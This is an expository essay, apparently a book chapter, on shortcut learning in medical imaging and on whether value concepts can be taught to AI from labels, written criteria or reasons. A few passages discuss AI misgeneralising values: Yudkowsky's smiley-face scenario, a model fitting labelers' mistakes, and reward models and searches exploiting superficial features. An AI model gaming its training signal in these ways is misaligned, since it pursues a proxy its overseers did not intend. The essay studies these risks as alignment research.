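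The network reached an AUC of 0.93 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.81 on those from Mount Sinai and 0.73 on those from the National Institutes of Health. Much of the combined score must have come from telling the hospitals apart. Ranking patients by hospital, without using the images, gave 0.86, and another network trained to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two. At a third hospital system, in Indiana, the first network reached 0.82, but that figure is imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

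Zech and colleagues then varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. They built training sets of the same size and overall pneumonia rate, but divided the cases differently between the two hospitals. A network trained with a pneumonia rate roughly ten times higher at one hospital than at the other did better on new images from those hospitals than a network trained on equal rates, but worse on images from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut, because only the link between hospital and disease had changed.

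D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this situation from underspecification. The Lyme example is underspecified because the right rule fits the training cases as well as the wrong one, so training could have produced either. In the pneumonia data, a network that ignored the hospital would have scored lower on held-out images from the same two hospitals. Collecting more images from those hospitals would only strengthen the shortcut. The developer has to balance the pneumonia rates between hospitals, remove the cue that identifies the hospital, or add hospitals where that cue doesn't predict pneumonia.

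The problem was even worse in networks trained to detect COVID-19. Early in the pandemic, researchers often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other people from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) describes how this lets a network learn to recognize datasets instead of illness. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) studied such networks in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They audited hundreds of versions and saw performance fall on new datasets, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* reports that the networks could rely on text markers and image borders.

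People use shortcuts too, like the baseball scouts who gave too much weight to a player's looks. But a person often knows what a cue means. A radiologist who sees a chest drain knows that the patient has already had treatment for a collapsed lung or something similar. A network that learns only from labels cannot distinguish a treatment from a symptom.

Current medical models still show signs of the problem. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that adds one disease to a real X-ray and leaves the rest of the image largely unchanged. Radiologists found 93% of the edited images realistic. In four existing models, adding one disease also changed the predictions for unrelated ones. Even in Ark+, the model least affected, adding a lung mass to a normal X-ray raised the predictions for every other disease by 20 to 58 percentile ranks. The models seem to have partly learned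 that patients with one disease tend to have others. The editing tool accounts for some of this, since it often enlarged the heart unintentionally, but that doesn't explain why adding fluid in the lungs changed the prediction for a hernia.

Training on edited images reduced the problem. A model trained this way reached an AUC of 0.75 for pneumonia on held-out images from its own source, compared with 0.68 for a similar model trained only on real images. On images from a Spanish hospital, the gain was smaller, from 0.664 to 0.675. The edited images also introduced a new shortcut. Each had only one added disease, and the new model tended to underestimate a disease when another was present.

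Other recent results are less clear. On one large X-ray collection, an older network detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.94 when a drain was visible and 0.77 when it wasn't. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier based on a newer model that had learned from images and medical reports. The gap was much smaller, with an AUC of 0.84 with a drain and 0.81 without. But they also looked at five images without a collapsed lung, and three of those labeled as having no drain did have one. Such errors mix the two groups, so the true gap may be larger.

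*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test of 20 pathology models on microscope images of tissue from 34 medical centers. Several of the models grouped images more by center than by biology. As the review points out, this alone doesn't prove that a model uses the center to make a diagnosis. When researchers removed most of the information about the hospital from one model, the AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.95 to 0.58, but the AUC for disease fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. The diagnosis evidently didn't need most of that information.

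Looking at the images won't reveal every shortcut. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists visible ones, such as surgeons' ink on skin and the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray, and others that people can't easily see. A useful first check is therefore to try predicting the label without the images, from the hospital, scanner or date alone. If one of these predicts the label well, a network can exploit it. To find out whether it does, the developer can test the network on hospitals absent from training, or alter the suspected cue and see whether the network's answer changes.

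### Whether experts notice that they are out of their depth

Unfamiliar cases would do less harm if experts could recognize them as unfamiliar. Groh and colleagues let physicians report their confidence on a slider that started at 50%, and most left it there. Among those who moved it, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was between 0.14 and 0.17, so confidence accounted for only about 2% to 3% of the variation in accuracy. Many of these cases were difficult to diagnose on any skin tone, so these correlations don't measure how well physicians detect unfamiliarity in particular.

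Primary-care physicians were 4.4 percentage points more likely to refer a patient with dark skin to a dermatologist, which suggests some awareness of their limits. *The impact of patient skin colour on diagnostic ability and confidence*, a small pilot study, found similar awareness in medical students, who were both less confident and less accurate about several conditions on non-white skin. But dermatologists recommended a biopsy less often when cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a potentially fatal cancer, appeared on dark skin, and a physician who doesn't suspect the cancer has no reason to feel unsure about missing it.

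The generated faces show this more clearly. Untrained ordinary people scored below chance at telling them from real ones. If they had known they couldn't tell the difference, they would have guessed and scored near chance, so something about the generated faces must have looked to them like evidence of a real person. Similarly, the features of *Emmaus* that deceived Bredius were the ones that made him sure it was genuine. Confidence can still be useful when people can detect some real difference. Gray and colleagues cite a study in which super-recognizers scored above chance on an older generator's faces, and their confidence rose with their accuracy.

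Networks' confidence is no more reliable. Pedersen and colleagues found that their classifiers had good AUCs but generally gave probabilities that were too extreme. The two retina networks' probabilities were similarly trustworthy on four cameras but not on the fifth, so checking confidence on familiar cases doesn't show that it will be reliable on others. A hatchery that wants to rely on its trainees' doubts should ask them how sure they are about every test bird and compare their confidence with their accuracy separately for each breed.

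## Whether value concepts can be learned the same way

When a hatchery doubts a trainee's answer, it can raise the bird or cut it open. Nothing comparable shows whether a remark was cruel. But people tell cruel remarks from merely blunt ones much as sexers tell males from females, quickly and without a definition. The likeness suggests an argument for teaching value-laden concepts with labeled examples:

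1. People can learn a category that nobody has defined from labeled examples, and then classify new cases of the same kind.
2. People also recognize value-laden concepts, such as cruel or fair, without being able to define them.
3. Competent judges can supply reliable labels for these concepts.
4. So a learner can acquire value-laden concepts from labeled examples, at least for cases like those in training.

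The conclusion doesn't strictly follow. Premise 1 is true of some undefined categories, but cruelty might not be one of them. The premise is also about people, so applying the conclusion to neural networks requires separate evidence. The argument could still be a good argument by analogy if cruelty resembles a broken hip in the ways that made broken hips learnable.

Premise 1 has good support where the sign is visible. Students learned to spot broken hips and to read heart recordings in an hour or two. Novices who practiced on thousands of mammograms learned much less, and pigeons memorized breast masses without learning anything that applied to new ones. Many of the human learners were also given arrows or a short introduction along with the labels. Children who learn the word "cruel" get even more help. A parent who says "Don't pull the cat's tail, it hurts her" gives a reason as well as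 a label, so children's success in learning the word shows little about what labels alone could teach.

### Thick concepts

Philosophers call cruel, selfish and courageous "thick" concepts, a term that Bernard Williams introduced in 1985. A thick concept both describes and evaluates, while a thin one, such as good or wrong, mainly evaluates. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains, an act can be bad in many ways, but it is selfish only if someone gives their own interests a certain priority over other people's.

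This might make thick concepts easy to teach. Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* borrows an imaginary tribe, the Kumi, from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. The Kumi call an act "gopa" if someone kills an outsider in the face of danger, and they glory in such killings. A visitor could learn to spot gopa acts from examples while finding them appalling. If "cruel" works like "gopa", a learner needs only the description to apply the word, whether or not they ever come to disapprove of cruelty.

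John McDowell argued in 1981 that a value-laden concept is not a neutral description with an attitude attached. If it were, an outsider who didn't understand the attitude could use the description to work out which acts insiders would apply the concept to. McDowell thinks no outsider could do this.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* illustrates this step with someone who doesn't understand the sexual morality behind "chaste" and tries to predict what insiders will call chaste next. Williams thought an anthropologist could do this only by imaginatively grasping the point of the word. Croom makes the same case for "courageous". If the word meant showing strength and determination in the face of conflict, it would apply to a man who resolutely slaps every crying baby in a hospital so that he can read in peace, but nobody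 would call him courageous. Requiring an "appropriate" kind of determination would exclude him, but only by putting an evaluation back into the description.

McDowell's idea, which philosophers call shapelessness, is that cruel acts have nothing in common that someone could pick out without an evaluative outlook. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen quotes the passage that philosophers usually cite for this idea, which is about transfer. McDowell writes that however long a list of labeled items someone has, there may be no way to group just those items in neutral terms, and so no way to master the word well enough "to go on to new cases". In the context model, which classifies a case by its similarity to stored examples, this would mean that no choice of neutral features and attention weights puts all cruel acts closer to one another than to other acts.

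### The reply from learnability

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that wrong acts must follow some pattern, even if nobody can state it. People learn a word like "wrong" from a finite number of cases, then apply it to new ones, and other speakers usually understand why. People couldn't do this if the cases had nothing in common that they could detect.

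This reply is strong against the view that moral judgments follow no pattern. It is weaker against McDowell, who can accept that there is a pattern but say that only people with the right outlook can see it. On his view, what cruel acts share is that they are cruel. The disagreement is therefore about whether someone could also identify the pattern in neutral terms. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, offers a limited defense of shapelessness against Jackson, Pettit and Smith.

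Most philosophers on both sides accept that two acts can't differ morally without differing in some other way. A complete list of possible acts, each described in full neutral detail and given a moral label, would therefore classify every case. They also agree that such a list wouldn't count as a moral principle, because it would be enormous, include irrelevant detail, and explain nothing. That might not matter to an engineer, since a network that had learned something like a small part of the list could still be useful for cases close to its training examples. It would have no basis for judging other cases.

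Väyrynen raises a different problem for McDowell. He finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature. The strongest conclusion he has seen anyone explicitly defend is that it may be true for all we know, and he adds that it may equally be false. He also argues that shapelessness, if it exists, isn't unique to values. Different pains may have nothing in common that anyone could describe without psychological terms, and the same may be true of beliefs, yet people learn to use the words "pain" and "belief". People could therefore still learn "cruel" from examples if it were shapeless, but only if they had some grasp of why people care about cruelty.

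Whether a neural network is an outsider depends on how it learned. A network that starts with random weights and sees only scenes marked "cruel" or "not cruel" is about as far outside as a learner can be. A large language model, however, has trained on insiders' arguments, apologies, novels and court judgments. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests that such models, by imitating human text, appear to learn the roles that words play in people's thinking, and so might approximate the meaning of many evaluative concepts. It also warns against treating evaluative concepts as simply features of a case. Researchers can test whether a language model predicts what insiders would call cruel, even if philosophers disagree about whether it has "imaginatively grasped" anything.

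Premise 2 is true, but experts' inability to state a rule doesn't show that no simple rule exists. People often recognize an ungrammatical sentence immediately without knowing the rule it breaks, and part of the sexers' skill turned out to be a rule about round and pointy beads. A judge who can't define cruelty may likewise be following a simple rule, a very complicated one, or none that an outsider could use.

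### Whether anyone can supply reliable labels

The analogy is weakest at premise 3. A surgeon can confirm that a hip is broken, but a judgment that something is cruel can usually be checked only against a consensus label. Feedback is also poorer. Hatcheries kept careful records of each sexer's mistakes, while someone who treats a friend unfairly may never hear about it. If the friend does complain, the complaint is another opinion, and the two may go on disagreeing. These are poor conditions for expert intuition, which needs valid cues and prompt, clear feedback.

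Disagreement is also a bigger problem without an outcome label. Biopsies could show that radiologists had detected something in half-second mammograms even though they disagreed, but no similar test could show this for a panel that disagreed as much about whether a set of wage offers was fair. Croom reports Williams's view that moral judgments are unlikely to converge as scientific ones do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the philosopher David McNaughton argued that people might reasonably be suspicious of the idea of a moral expert.

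Many value judgments are widely shared, however. Hardly anyone thinks it acceptable to torture babies for fun, or to refuse directions to someone who is lost. Philosophers generally agree that people know the answer in some particular cases, whether or not they think morality consists of principles. Almost anyone's labels would do for cases this clear, but a learner trained only on such cases would get little help with the ones where people hesitate.

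Wide agreement can also come from values that other people reject. Many people avoid the words "lewd" and "blasphemous" because they don't accept the moral outlook behind them. A network could learn to predict a strict community's use of "lewd" almost perfectly, and it would have learned that community's sexual morality.

How much this matters varies with the concept. If everyone in a town finds a gesture disrespectful and takes offense at it, the gesture is rude there. A survey of the town comes close to an outcome label for rudeness, because rudeness is mostly a matter of how people react. Injustice is different, since people commonly think that whole societies have been wrong about it. A survey would show what a society believed, but not whether the belief was right. Premise 3 is therefore fairly safe for rudeness and the clearest cruelties, but doubtful for contested questions of justice.

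### Facts that the case doesn't show

Consent, promises and intentions often decide a value judgment, but they may not be visible in the scene being judged. For example, a video of a man driving off in his neighbor's car doesn't show whether the neighbor gave permission. A mammogram, by contrast, contains whatever radiologists respond to in half a second, even though nobody can say what it is.

In an example from Jackson, Pettit and Smith, someone breaks a promise, which seems wrong until it emerges that breaking it was necessary to save a life. It seems wrong again when it turns out that many more people died as a result. *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (Nate Jackson, 2016) retells two examples from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but not if the lender stole it. And a father who hurts his daughter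 to get a pin out of her heel does nothing wrong if there is no painless way to do it, though he might look cruel on video.

Training examples with the same input can have different labels. Suppose that 100 videos of people driving off in a car look alike, and that the driver had the owner's permission in 80 of them. A learner that sees only the videos can do no better than answer "not theft" every time, which is right in 80% of cases. More videos like these would not raise its accuracy, but asking the owners whether they gave permission would.

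Dancy's examples support holism, the view that a fact can count for an act in one setting, against it in another, and not at all in a third. The fact that a remark is funny may be a reason to make it at a party and a reason not to make it at a funeral. A formula that gives each fact a fixed weight, like the ones that imitated Goldberg's clinicians, can't represent this. A network can, but it may need examples of many combinations of facts. Ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways, and twenty in more than a million. If every combination needed its own label, no training set would be large enough.

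People can probably learn value concepts from cases to some extent. The encyclopedia's entry on particularism describes an argument by Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge that people could not judge new situations reliably unless a limited number of facts mattered and affected one another in regular ways. Even Dancy accepts that people can become competent in a domain from particular cases. *Particularism, Perception and Judgement* (Smith, 2006) explains that he thinks a principle drawn from those cases can remind people of the importance a fact can have. Other philosophers reply to McKeever and Ridge that moral wisdom may be a wide-ranging skill that can still fail in completely new circumstances. This view fits best with the perceptual studies, in which learners often did well on cases similar to those they had trained on but much worse on very different ones.

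### Changing a judgment for a reason

People can also change a value judgment without seeing another example. Someone who learns that the book was stolen revises the verdict at once.

Perceptual learning seems to work differently. Burnston (2021), in *Perceptual Learning, Categorical Perception, and Cognitive Permeation*, argues that people learn to perceive a category by interacting with its members, and that beliefs only direct them to the right things. If someone hands over an unfamiliar object and says "this is a glunk", the sentence helps, but it would help just as much if glunks looked completely different. Burnston adds that a useful description has to use features the learner can already perceive. The instruction sheet for sorting chicks fits this account, because the novices could already tell a ball from an upside-down pine tree and needed to know where to look.

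The sheet also shows that words can improve perceptual judgments quickly, but it only helped novices apply a standard that was already fixed, since no argument can change a chick's sex. A moral argument can change the standard itself. Someone who becomes convinced that lobsters feel pain may start to call a familiar way of cooking them cruel, and may then reconsider crabs and shrimp without anyone having labeled those cases.

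*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) centers its criticism of Delphi, a language model trained to give moral verdicts, on the claim that ethics essentially involves debate, which language models can't take part in because they lack agency. A model might predict people's judgments well without taking part in their debates, so its lack of agency matters less here than the possibility that debate will change those judgments. A training set records what its labelers thought when they labeled it, and they may since have heard a better argument. Williams described how someone from an unreflective society might ask whether its thick concepts were the right ones to use, and then give some of them up. Labels the person gave before then would still accurately record how they used to judge.

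### When past use does not settle the answer

So far, the difficulty has been that a learner might miss the right answer. But in some new cases, people's past use of a word may not determine the right answer.

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this possibility open texture. In a passage Zeifert quotes in *Rethinking Hart*, Waismann says that nobody can foresee all the conditions in which people will use a term, so "there will always remain a margin of uncertainty". His example was a creature that looks and purrs like a cat, then grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. People using the word "cat" had never had to deal with such a creature. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann doesn't properly separate what a word means from what speakers are in a position to know. The distinction matters for labels because further investigation could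 find the answer if the meaning already covers the giant cat and people just haven't worked it out, but people will have to decide if the meaning leaves the case open.

New technology regularly creates cases where it is unclear whether a value-laden concept applies. Suppose a singer agreed years ago that a company could use recordings of her voice, and software can now make that voice sing anything. It is unclear whether she consented to this, and earlier examples of consent may not settle the question, because nobody involved in them had to consider such software.

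Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a more radical doubt, which Saul Kripke developed in 1982. Kripke imagines a skeptic who questions the ordinary assumption, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, that what people meant by a word in the past determines how they should use it now. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, someone who has never added a number larger than 57 works out that 68 + 57 is 125. The skeptic suggests that by "plus" this person had always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum for small numbers and 5 for everything else. Every sum the person has done fits both addition and quus. *Meaning and Rule-Following*, a teaching handout, applies the doubt to a category. If someone has used the word "bos" for cows and never met a purple one, their past use does not determine whether a purple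 cow is a bos.

Kripke rejects the natural reply that the person was always inclined to answer 125. He argues that people are also inclined to make mistakes, so an inclination can't show which answer is correct. The solution he finds in Wittgenstein is that the community counts someone as meaning "plus" if their answers agree with everyone else's.

This problem arises for every word, so it is no special reason to doubt that machines can learn values. In practice, people who have learned addition all extend "plus" in the same way without effort. But competent speakers may extend "consent" in different ways, as with the singer's voice, and then the problem becomes practical as well as philosophical.

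It also differs from underspecification, where a right answer exists even if the training labels don't reveal it. For an open case, someone has to explain what would make an answer correct before anyone can score a learner on it. There are several candidates:

- **What competent judges would say now.** A survey can measure this, but the judges can never all be wrong.
- **What they would say if they knew the relevant facts and had heard the arguments.** This allows for shared mistakes, but a tester can only estimate it.
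- **What a court or community goes on to decide.** Until then, a learner can only predict the decision.
- **A moral truth that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.** Even unanimous and well-informed judges might then be wrong, and no test could directly show it.

### The smiling faces

The best-known argument that labels can't convey a human value is that two different concepts can fit the same examples. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the basic values of more intelligent machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, suggested that a machine with those values might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognize expressions better than people do and certainly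 wouldn't be fooled by smiley faces.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories* (2008), answers with two small datasets, which come to this:

| Case | "Smiling person" | "Anything smile-shaped" |
|---|---|---|
| Training: three smiles | Yes | Yes |
| Training: frowns, cats, a boat, a car | No | No |
| New: another smile | Yes | Yes |
| New: frowns, cats, galaxies | No | No |
| New: molecular smiley faces | No | **Yes** |

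A machine that picked the second concept would be correctly applying a concept that nobody wanted it to learn. Yudkowsky also calculates how many concepts are possible. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept can include or exclude each image, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. No realistic set of labels could rule out more than a tiny share of them, so which one a machine learns depends on how it generalizes.

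This also applies to chicks and hips, but Yudkowsky's second point is specific to values. He thinks whether something counts as a smile depends on what the person judging it wants. Someone sorting works of art would say the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is a painting. Hibbard rejects the molecular smiley because he knows what he wants the machine to do, and this knowledge isn't in the photographs. Yudkowsky also mentions Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive. Pictures of living and dead ancient Greeks couldn't teach a machine whether ending her life support was murder, because nobody then had faced the considerations that made her case hard.

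He also objects that even a machine with exactly Hibbard's concept of a human smile might, once powerful enough, wire people's faces into permanent smiles. In that case the mistake would be making smiles the goal, since the machine had learned the concept correctly.

Among critics who expect capable models to learn human concepts naturally, some think that Yudkowsky misrepresents Hibbard, who wanted machines to learn about happiness from voices and body language as well as faces. Others reject the calculation because the number of concepts that fit the labels matters little if real networks strongly favor a few of them, and networks classify new photographs far better than they could by choosing among those concepts at random. Critics also point out that a language model has learned about smiles, happiness and sculpture before anyone gives it an example of what to value, so the examples only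 have to indicate which familiar concept the teacher means. Current models can readily explain why a microscopic smiley face isn't a happy person.

The critics are right that counting concepts doesn't show which one a network will learn. The idea that a very capable machine would lack the ordinary concept of a smile also looks much less plausible now than it did in 2008. But networks don't always learn the concept a person would. The pneumonia network could have learned about lungs, but it relied partly on which hospital the image came from.

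A model may also understand a concept without using it to fit the labels. A capable model could understand both "cruel" and "what these labelers would call cruel", and every label that fits the first also fits the second. The two concepts differ only where the labelers are mistaken, uninformed or easy to mislead, and their labels can't show which one the model is using.

How people use the learned concept matters too. Critics note that the most typical face from an image generator looks like an ordinary person, but searching for whatever a classifier scores highest is a different procedure. In the earlier example of a network with one feature, the score keeps rising as x increases, so a search for the most B-like case would move farther from every training example. A classifier that works well on the cases people bring to it may therefore do badly when a powerful system searches for cases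 that score highly.

### What the perceptual evidence does and does not predict

The studies of people, animals and networks support some predictions about a learner trained on labeled examples of a value-laden concept:

- It will probably label new instances much as its labelers would, provided that they are fairly consistent, the examples are varied, and the case includes the facts that decide it.
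- It will reproduce mistakes and moral outlooks that the labelers share.
- A high score on new instances will be weak evidence about unfamiliar cases, where two learners with the same score may disagree.
- Its confidence may not fall when a case is unfamiliar.

The same studies don't license these predictions:

- That the labels are correct. The best perceptual studies could check theirs against surgery or biopsies.
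- That more examples will make up for a missing fact, such as whether someone gave permission.
- That the learner will change its judgments when it hears a good reason. Pigeons and X-ray networks had no way to receive one.
- That the learner must fail on unfamiliar value judgments. A pigeon knows nothing about medicine, while a language model has trained on a vast record of people discussing what is cruel or fair. Only tests of language models can show how much this helps.
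- That a model which recognizes cruelty will avoid it. The learners in these studies only had to sort cases, and nobody tested what else they would do with the concept.

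## Teaching a model value judgments by examples, written criteria or reasons

Developers can try to teach a language model to recognize a cruel or well-written reply by giving it human-judged examples, written criteria, or explanations of why particular judgments are right. Parents mix all three when they teach children, but developers can use each separately and compare the results.

### How each kind of material enters training

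Examples usually enter through a reward model, a network that gives every reply a score. People see two replies to the same request and pick the better one. If the reward model gives the replies the scores r(a) and r(b), the usual formula for the probability that people prefer a is

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

A reply that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The language model then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. This is close to label-only training, because nobody has to say why one reply was better. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, warn that reward models need large numbers of comparisons and tend to pick up superficial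 features, such as length and formatting, and the biases of the people who made the choices.

Written criteria enter through a judge, a second language model that receives the reply together with the criteria. A constitution is a general statement of how the model should behave, while a rubric is a checklist, often for a single request. In one version that Gunjal and colleagues tested, the judge sets cⱼ to 1 if the reply meets criterion j and to 0 if it doesn't, and the reward is

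r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

The weight wⱼ reflects how much the criterion matters. Gunjal and colleagues used 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones, and 0.9 for avoiding a likely mistake. Suppose someone asks how to bury a dog that died this morning. The criteria might be that the reply acknowledges the loss (1.0), explains how deep to dig (0.7), mentions pet cemeteries (0.3), and avoids blaming the owner (0.9). A reply that does everything except acknowledge the loss scores 1.9 / 2.9, or about 0.66. The score is a weighted sum of cues, as in the formulas that imitated Goldberg's clinicians, but a language model measures the cues.

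Developers can teach a language model reasons through ordinary training text. They collect or generate passages in which somebody explains a judgment, and the model learns to predict each passage piece by piece. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has come to rely more on this method. In January 2026 it replaced its simple list of principles for Claude with a new constitution. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes the constitution as teaching the chatbot how to think as well as what to do.

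### Three ways to predict what people will like

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much of people's preferences written criteria can capture. They collected 2.8 million texts that people had already accepted, rejected, given prizes or voted on, and set up 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, creative writing and humor. One task is to predict which papers a conference accepted, and another is to predict which stories readers upvoted. The texts received 317 million judgments in all, mostly votes and similar reactions.

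For each task, Spangher and colleagues compared three predictors:

- **Programs** check whatever a computer can verify by a fixed procedure, such as how long a text is or whether a change to some code makes a failing test pass.
- **Programs and written criteria** add judgments by a language model, which scores every text on criteria such as "no stumbles read aloud" or "micro-tension keeps pages turning".
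- **The full model** is a language model trained on the texts themselves and how people had judged them, with the criterion scores as additional input in some versions.

The researchers used several automated methods to produce the criteria. In one, a language model is given labeled texts and proposes criteria that might explain the labels, much as GPT-4o extracted the tutors' steps. The researchers repeated the search on many of the tasks until new rounds added little, and estimated how much undiscovered criteria could still contribute.

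They scored each predictor by its AUC on held-out texts. For story upvotes, this is the chance that a random popular story outscores a random unpopular one. If two popular stories score 0.9 and 0.4, and two unpopular ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the popular story scores higher in three of the four possible popular-unpopular pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect ranking would give 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a cutoff.

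### The gap for story upvotes

The articulability gap is the full model's AUC minus the AUC of the programs and written criteria. On stories from r/WritingPrompts, a forum where people write short fiction in response to a prompt, the criteria reached an AUC of .665 and the full model .792, a gap of .127.

Guessing would score an AUC of .5, so the full model predicts .792 − .5 = .292 of signal. The criteria capture .665 − .5 = .165 of it, or about 57%, and the other 43% is the gap. Programs alone scored .609, which is .109 above guessing, or about 37% of the signal. These are shares of AUC, not of information in the strict sense, but Spangher and colleagues found that measuring information in bits ranked the tasks in nearly the same order.

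The share depends on the ceiling, which was the trader's own consistency in the melon example and is the full model's accuracy here. A better full model would therefore widen the gap even if readers' taste stayed the same. The model in this study was fairly small, with 8 billion adjustable numbers, and its accuracy on stories was still rising as the researchers added training data.

### What else the full model might have learned

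A model trained on upvotes learns whatever predicts upvotes, including things that have nothing to do with good writing. Spangher and colleagues listed 70 such features for the stories, such as many short paragraphs or many dialogue marks. When they statistically removed whatever these features could predict, the full model's AUC fell from .792 to .737. That leaves a gap of .072 between the full model and the criteria, which account for 70% of the signal instead of 57%. The adjustment may be too severe, because a feature such as length can be a shortcut and also correlate with better writing. It also lowers only the full model's score, not the criteria's.

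The same adjustment had a larger effect elsewhere. The full model stayed ahead of the criteria in only three of 13 tasks: story upvotes, citations of academic papers, and a task about public comments on proposed regulations, where the lead was .005. Spangher and colleagues regard the other ten results as uninformative because the adjustment also removes real differences in quality. That's a fair defense, but their claim that gaps exist in every field then rests mostly on unadjusted scores.

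The time of posting is an even bigger problem for the stories. Knowing only when each story was posted and how early it appeared among the replies to its prompt was enough to predict upvotes with an AUC of .829, better than the full model, which saw only text. But the text may partly reveal the timing, for example if the first replies tend to be short. When the researchers compared only stories from similar positions in the reply order, about 70% of the gap remained. So posting order explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it, just as hospital explained part of the pneumonia network's score.

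In another of their experiments, a language model wrote a 60-word description of each story without knowing how popular it was, and the researchers trained a new model on the descriptions and the upvotes. With all 76,867 training stories, this model reached .771, compared with .802 for one trained on the stories themselves. The descriptions recovered 77% of that model's advantage over the criteria. In a smaller trial, removing all evaluative language from the descriptions made almost no difference. This suggests that most of what the criteria miss can be described one story at a time. But nobody managed to write a general list of which contents readers like, and the model had to learn that from examples.

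### Where the gap is large

The table gives the AUCs for six of the tasks. The last column is the criteria's share of the predictable signal, before any adjustment for shortcuts.

| Task | Programs | With written criteria | Full model | Criteria's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story upvotes | .609 | .665 | .792 | 57% |
| How often others cite a paper | .695 | .724 | .888 | 58% |
| Whether maintainers accept a code change | .550 | .638 | .692 | 72% |
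| Joke upvotes | .634 | .721 | .760 | 85% |
| Whether an agency responds to a public comment | .711 | .791 | .832 | 88% |
| Whether a math solution matches the editors' approach | .708 | .772 | .785 | 95% |

Spangher and colleagues had expected humor to be one of the hardest fields to put into words, but written criteria such as "misdirection/reveal" captured most of it. The gaps between the written criteria and the full model were largest in creative writing and academic peer review. These gaps affect which text a system would choose. When the two picked different papers as most likely to be highly cited, the full model's choice did better 4.4 times as often as the criteria's choice. For stories, the ratio was 1.5 to 1.

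Gaps also tended to be larger when more people took part in each judgment, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. This fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge but is weak support for it. In tasks such as story upvotes, the models are predicting the number of people who voted. In other tasks, the number mostly reflects the kind of decision, since one person accepts an answer, about four review a paper, and a crowd votes. Crowds may differ from editors in other ways, such as how much they depend on what they happen to see first.

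A gap can also come from combining labels from groups that disagree. One task was to predict which posts moderators had removed from four forums for fiction and discussion of books and television. With one set of weights for all four forums, the criteria scored .606, compared with .889 for the full model. The same criteria scored between .70 and .84 when fitted to each forum separately. The moderators' standards had looked hard to express partly because different forums weighted the same criteria differently. Fitting subfields separately did not close the gap in eight other tasks, so this isn't a general explanation. But developers who combine labels from several communities should check for such differences before concluding that nobody can state the standard.

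Spangher and colleagues stress that they have not shown that the gap is tacit knowledge. They ruled out several other explanations, including too few criteria, poor wording and a weak judge, but the gap is still only a difference between two predictors. No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, and an experienced editor might name something the automated search missed.

Almost all of these tasks also concern quality or popularity rather than morality. The removed posts come closest to a moral judgment, but a moderator may have removed a post only because it broke a rule about format. A gap of 43% for story upvotes can't be used to estimate the gap for judgments such as "cruel" or "fair".

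### When the criteria become the target

A predictor that ranks existing texts well may work badly as a reward, because reinforcement learning searches for replies that score highly. Spangher and colleagues did not train a model against their criteria, but researchers working on rubrics have trained models against theirs.

Early results favored written criteria. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model to answer medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics by physicians. The model scored 23.9% when the judge in training rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric, and 35.9% when the judge also had a rubric for the question. Another language model had written those rubrics from reference answers. Rubrics written by physicians led to a similar score, 34.8%. In a related experiment, a fixed list of general criteria for every question did worse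 than a separate rubric for each question. The judge also did better when it used the rubric to give one overall rating than when the researchers added up the criteria with fixed weights.

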